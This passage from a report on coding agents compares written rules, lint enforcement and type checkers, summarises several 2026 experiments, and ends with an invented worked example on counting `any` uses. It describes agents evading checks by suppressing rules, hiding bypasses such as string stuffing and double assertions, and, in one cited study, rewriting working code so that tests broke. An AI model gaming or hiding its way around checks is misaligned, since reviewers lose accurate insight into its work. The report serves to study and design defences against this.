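| With comments from an AI reviewer | 50% | 52% | 7.7 minutes |
| With automatic checks | 88% | 57% | 7.0 minutes |

Enforcement worked better than the written rules alone, and the agents also fixed slightly more bugs. But Sharma judged compliance with the same checks that had given the agents feedback, which favors enforcement. An AI reviewer that read the final code found no faults in 30% of changes made with the checks and 29% of those made without them, so the checks may have improved only what they measured. The 50% in the middle row is doubtful because the paper gives the same figures for the AI reviewer's verdict on that code, and one set may be a copying error.

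Teams often write down rules that a tool could enforce. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) found such rules, including limits on line length, in the instruction files of 58 out of 100 popular projects. They recommend removing these rules because a linter checks them more reliably and because the rules distract the agent from other instructions. They didn't test whether removal helps agents. The language model that searched for the rules was given only the instruction files, not the linter settings, so in some projects the written rule may have been the only protection.

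Written rules can also become outdated without anyone noticing. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave agents instruction files that contradicted the existing code. About 4% of the agents' choices matched the code, and in 20 of 80 runs Codex rewrote working code to fit the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. When one sentence was added to the instructions, 91% of choices matched the code. An outdated lint rule would have been easier to spot, because it would have reported errors in the existing code as soon as it ran.

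### Does a type checker help the agent?

If a type checker also helps agents finish their work, teams have another reason to keep it on. Pyrefly's *Talk*, from a 2026 typing conference, reports an experiment on whether it does, run by the team that makes Pyrefly, Meta's Python type checker. The team has an interest in the result, though it also reported results that don't favor Pyrefly.

| | Well-typed code | Poorly typed code |
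|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Meta's internal benchmark | Public benchmark of bug fixes |
| Type checker | Pyre, Meta's older checker | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Tasks solved | Rose from about 80% to 84% | No meaningful change |

In poorly typed code, the errors distracted the agents, which often fixed nearby type errors instead of doing the task. The Pyrefly team attributes the different results to how well typed the code was, but the two experiments also used different tasks, checkers and models. The gain from 80% to 84% is also small. Reliably detecting it would take about 1,400 tasks in each of two separate groups, or fewer if both groups attempted the same tasks, and the talk doesn't give the number of tasks used.

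The timing of the feedback also mattered. Agents responded best when they got the checker's results after every edit, as a separate message. When the checker ran only once at the end, they never went back to fix anything. A final check can still help, since Sharma's agents repaired code when the system sent it back to them. A team probably needs both frequent feedback to help the agent and a final check that rejects code with errors.

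The Pyrefly team measured whether agents completed tasks, but not how they got rid of type errors. An agent that is very sensitive to these errors, as the team found Claude to be, might fix more of them or add more `Any`.

### What researchers have tested on agents

Most of the measures in this section rest on reasoning or on experience with human developers:

| Measure | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
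| Automatic checks made from written rules | A controlled comparison, judged by the same checks |
| Type checker after every edit | A comparison by the checker's makers |
| Ban on unsafe code | IDEAS usually succeeded under one, but had no group without the ban |
| Explained `@ts-expect-error` comments | Pohle's experiment, with no comparison group |
| Strict type settings and `no-explicit-any` | No published test of their effect on bypasses |
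| Reports of useless suppressions | None |
| Bulk suppressions | None |
| Rules against suppressing other rules | None |

The immediate effect of some measures is clear without experiments. For example, code with an unsafe block won't build under an enforced `forbid`. But researchers haven't tested whether agents then write safe code, give up, or find a way around the rule that is harder to see.

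### The case against strict defaults

Strict rules produce false alarms and warnings that are correct by the linter's rules but unhelpful. Hu and colleagues describe a developer who named a function `getvalue` to match an outside library, and Pylint flagged the name for its style. An agent that isn't allowed to suppress that warning would have to rename the function, which would make the code less consistent.

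Automatic checks made from written rules have the same problem. In a sample of the violations that Sharma's system reported, human reviewers judged 17% to be false. The system deliberately interprets vague rules strictly, so "Use pnpm" blocks three other package managers everywhere in the project. Sharma argues that a wrongly blocked agent at least prompts someone to clarify the rule. That is reasonable if someone is available, but an agent working overnight may be stuck.

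Strict rules can also block legitimate work, such as the necessary suppressions in Pohle's experiment. In Sharma's experiment, Pylint itself had the most checks of any project, at 135. Agents solved three of its six tasks without the checks and none with them. Six tasks are far too few to conclude that the checks caused the difference, especially since agents solved more tasks overall with them, but an average gain can include a loss in one project.

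The most serious objection to a ban is that it may replace a visible bypass with a hidden one, such as string stuffing. The decision rule predicts this, but the evidence that bans cause it is still anecdotal.

These objections apply mainly to strict rules without exceptions. If an agent can ask for an exception, a false alarm takes a person a few minutes to resolve, and the agent has less reason to hide what it is doing. thailint provides suggested wording for such a request, in which the agent names the error, says what it has tried and proposes a justification. The team has to answer these requests, which takes significant time when agents write a lot of code.

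### One project under three setups

Suppose the shop's program has grown and now contains 200 uses of `any`. In one month, an agent first writes 30 more, 20 for convenience and 10 out of necessity. Of the 30, 18 are in old files and 12 in new ones. All the figures are invented.

In the permissive setup, no rule reports `any`. In the strict setup, the team turns on `no-explicit-any`, gets 200 errors, and has no time to fix them, so it adds a comment at the top of each old file that switches the rule off. In the third setup, the team uses ESLint's command to record the 200 old violations, and a gatekeeper refuses any increase in the recorded counts. Each new exception needs a comment that covers only one line and gives a reason that a person approves.

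| | Permissive | Strict, old files exempt | Strict, exceptions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| New `any` the rule doesn't report | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| New `any` the rule reports | 0 | 12 | 30 |
| Agent replaces with a precise type | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Person approves an exception | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Total `any` after a month | 230 | 222 | 210 |

The strict setup prevents only eight uses of `any`, because the comments on the old files hide new violations as well as old ones. The third setup prevents all 20 convenience bypasses, but a person has to read ten requests instead of four. If that person approves every request without reading it, the agent could ask for 30 exceptions and the total would be 230 again.

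The table also assumes that the agent replaces each convenient `any` with a correct type and doesn't replace old violations with new ones in the same file. If the agent used double assertions in five of the 20 cases, the count would still be 210, but the checker would accept five types that nobody had verified. The team could look for double assertions with another lint rule and have a reviewer read a random sample of the agent's repairs, which might reveal workarounds that no rule covers yet.
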